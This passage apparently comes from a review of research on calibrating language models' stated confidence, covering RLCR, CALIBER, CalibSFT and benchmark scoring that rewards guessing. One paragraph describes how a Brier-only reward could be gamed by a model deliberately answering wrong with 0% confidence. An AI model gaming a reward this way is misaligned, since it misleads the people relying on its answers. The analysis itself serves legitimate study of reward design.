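The paper's second measure, faithfulness divergence, needs care because it has little to do with internal confidence. It measures how far a reader's belief has to move on learning whether the answer was right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$):

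$$\mathrm{FD}=(\alpha+\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+y,\;\beta+1-y)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\bigr)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The measure sensibly penalises confident mistakes most when readers agree about how confident the text sounds, but it is not a proper score. If answers are right 90% of the time and $\alpha+\beta$ is 20, wording that readers take to mean 90% has an expected divergence of 0.46, compared with 0.30 for wording they take to mean 80%. Some of the reported reductions, which reach 66%, may therefore come from excessive caution.

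Rewriting can reduce faithfulness in the sense used by Yona's team. In the example, the rewritten text expresses 50% confidence in an answer the model gave 70% of the time. A correction for accuracy has to introduce such a gap wherever the internal confidence is miscalibrated. However, rewriting can add a signal that the original hedges did not contain, so it could improve discrimination in a way that remapping cannot. It requires generating 20 answers to every question.

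### A reward for the right number

Training can reward a model for stating the true probability. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$. If the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, its expected value is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $q$, and it is highest when $q=p$. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, stating 70% confidence gives an average score of −0.21, and stating 100% gives −0.30.

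Used alone, this reward lets a model earn the best possible score, zero, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding one point for a right answer, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With an honest $q$, the expected total is $p-p(1-p)$, or $p^2$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic reward, which is also proper, would not fix the problem, because even with the added point, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberate mistake.

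The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a number. For comparison, they trained the same model with only the point for a right answer, and also paired that version with a second model trained to predict its mistakes. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets:

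| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.397 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.533 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 0.630 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.539 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, with second model | 0.630 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.539 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.621 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.562 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. But the ECE of 0.03 makes the result look stronger than it is. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that always wrote "62%" would have scored about 0.24. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's ECE was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. After training on mathematics instead, RLCR and the second model had the same ECE on mathematics problems, 0.10, but the second model separated right answers from wrong ones better,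 with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, and little came from asking the model to think about uncertainty. When the model trained only for correct answers was asked to write the same uncertainty analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped the analysis.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

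RLCR trains a model to state a single confidence, after its answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that confidence before reasoning concerns a different event. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds six times. Before it starts, the right confidence is 75% for every attempt. Once it has an answer, its confidence should reflect whether that particular answer is right, so the six successes and two failures should get different numbers. CALIBER has the model state both confidences. The target for the first is the success rate across all the attempts, and the target for the second is the correctness of the individual answer.

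On 1,000 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.092 and 0.753 for RLCR. With 30 billion parameters, the two methods were nearly equal. Finlay and colleagues chose the best stage of each training run by its ECE and AUROC on these same problems, so the results overstate how well every method performs, and the tests on other subjects are more reliable.

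On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger CALIBER model had an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.130 for RLCR. RLCR's accuracy was also lower, at 42.8%, compared with 59.9% for training only for correct answers. Under the theorem behind RLCR, the best possible solution can be calibrated without losing accuracy, but the theorem does not guarantee that a training run will find that solution. On SimpleQA, where the larger CALIBER model answered only 5% of questions correctly, its ECE was still 0.399.

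The team swapped the two targets to check whether the match between confidence and target mattered. With the swap, the smaller model's ECE on mathematics was slightly lower, at 0.024. But both models had a higher ECE on the other three question sets, and the smaller model's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.296 to 0.529.

### Numbers a model never tries

A reward can only act on numbers the model writes during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, looked at three reasoning models before any such training and found that fewer than 5% of their stated confidences were below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model writes the confidence $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so and $J$ the average reward, then the push on the logit of $c_i$ is

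$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Suppose the right confidence is 40% and the model always writes either "40%" or "95%". Training pushes the model towards "40%" about 90 times more weakly if it writes that once in 1,000 answers than if it writes that once in ten.

This may explain why Qwen3-8B kept using a few high numbers throughout RLCR training. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In the training run that the team plots, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and they conclude that the model only shifted between the numbers it already favoured to bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy. But in their benchmark results, average AUROC over eight mathematics tests rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after RLCR.

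The remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). For a question with a 60% success rate, right answers get 80% and wrong ones 30%. CalibSFT then uses equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that low confidences are no longer rare, and trains the model to copy the reasoning only from right answers. Starting RLCR from this model reduced the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. AUROC rose to 0.863 in mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 on other subjects. Four other training methods also improved on both measures.

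### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Most benchmarks also give a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this keeps models guessing. Some errors are unavoidable at first. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, so a model that abstains scores lower on them than one that guesses.

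"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question include a confidence target $t$, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a loss of $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. This is the earlier rule for choices under penalty, with the threshold stated in the question, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above $t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which contradicts its formula).

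Suppose a model has 95% confidence on 50 questions and 30% on another 50, and is right that often. It can answer everything or decline the second half:

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy-only score | Score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 62.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | −50 |
| Declines the second half | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 40 |

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, for every confidence threshold $t$ stated in the prompt, it answers when its chance of being correct is above $t$ and declines otherwise. An analyst can check this from the answers alone, without assigning probabilities to hedges. They want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to state a threshold and penalise wrong answers accordingly, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if models score better on the main benchmarks by guessing.

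The argument explains guessing better than it explains false certainty. If a grader marks only the answer, "Canberra, but I'm only 30% sure" scores the same as "definitely Canberra", so a model that answers gains nothing by hiding its doubts. The pressure to sound sure probably comes from elsewhere. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which can score confident, fluent answers higher than accurate ones. Kalai's team also concedes that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedges and the size of a mistake.

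Another objection is that current models may not follow the rule. When researchers told ten models from 2025 the penalty for a mistake, the models still answered nearly everything. Yang and Wang (2026) had a more encouraging result in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. They asked for calculations about steel beams and spinning disks, some loaded or spun beyond the point of failure, so the right response was to decline. Claude Opus 5 accepted nine of 18 impossible disks under the ordinary prompt and none when the prompt stated a confidence target. Incentives were only part of the problem, though. On new designs, Opus 5 accepted some impossible ones when asked for a full set of results, but rejected all of them when asked only whether they were feasible.

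Neither experiment is conclusive, because Kalai's proposal is meant to change what developers train for, and a model trained on such scores might behave differently from one given the rule only in a prompt. Stating the target also makes the scoring fairer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applied a penalty of 4, equivalent to a target of 80%, to commercial systems that search documents, without including the target in their instructions. The results show how the products behave as sold, but a system tuned for a target of 50% would lose points for behaving as its makers intended.

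### Gains in one measure and losses in another

Several of these studies measured both calibration and discrimination, and the two did not always improve together:

| Correction | Model and questions | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 0.687, 0.030 | 0.516, 0.516 |
| CalibSFT alone | Qwen3-8B, subjects other than mathematics | 0.469, 0.255 | 0.657, 0.612 |
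| C3RL, another confidence reward | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.344, 0.281 | 0.719, 0.684 |
| Training confidence only before the answer | 30-billion-parameter model, mathematics | 0.137, 0.023 | 0.609, 0.508 |
| RLCR | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.344, 0.145 | 0.719, 0.824 |
| CALIBER | 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics | 0.208, 0.028 | 0.644, 0.806 |

The fourth row, from Finlay's comparison, has an ECE almost as low as CALIBER's at that size, 0.022, but the model's confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A developer who looked only at ECE would have little reason to prefer CALIBER.

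The training studies provide much less evidence about the other three properties. Their main results compare stated confidence with correctness rather than internal confidence, and Liu's team had found that methods aimed at accuracy can make wording less faithful. For readers, the main exception is Band's training, which lowered the ECE of human forecasts while keeping their accuracy about the same.

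There is only limited evidence that expressed confidence responds to evidence. Outside mathematics, the smaller CALIBER model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points after reasoning to a right answer and lowered it by 3.6 points after reasoning to a wrong one. These changes are in the right direction but small for a model that was wrong on most questions in two of the three sets. Damani and colleagues added up the confidence their model gave to different answers to the same question. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA and above 1 on other sets, though closer to 1 than after training for right answers only.

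The HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs would allow a more direct test. An analyst could fix one answer and check whether the trained model's stated confidence in it falls when the supporting paragraph is removed.
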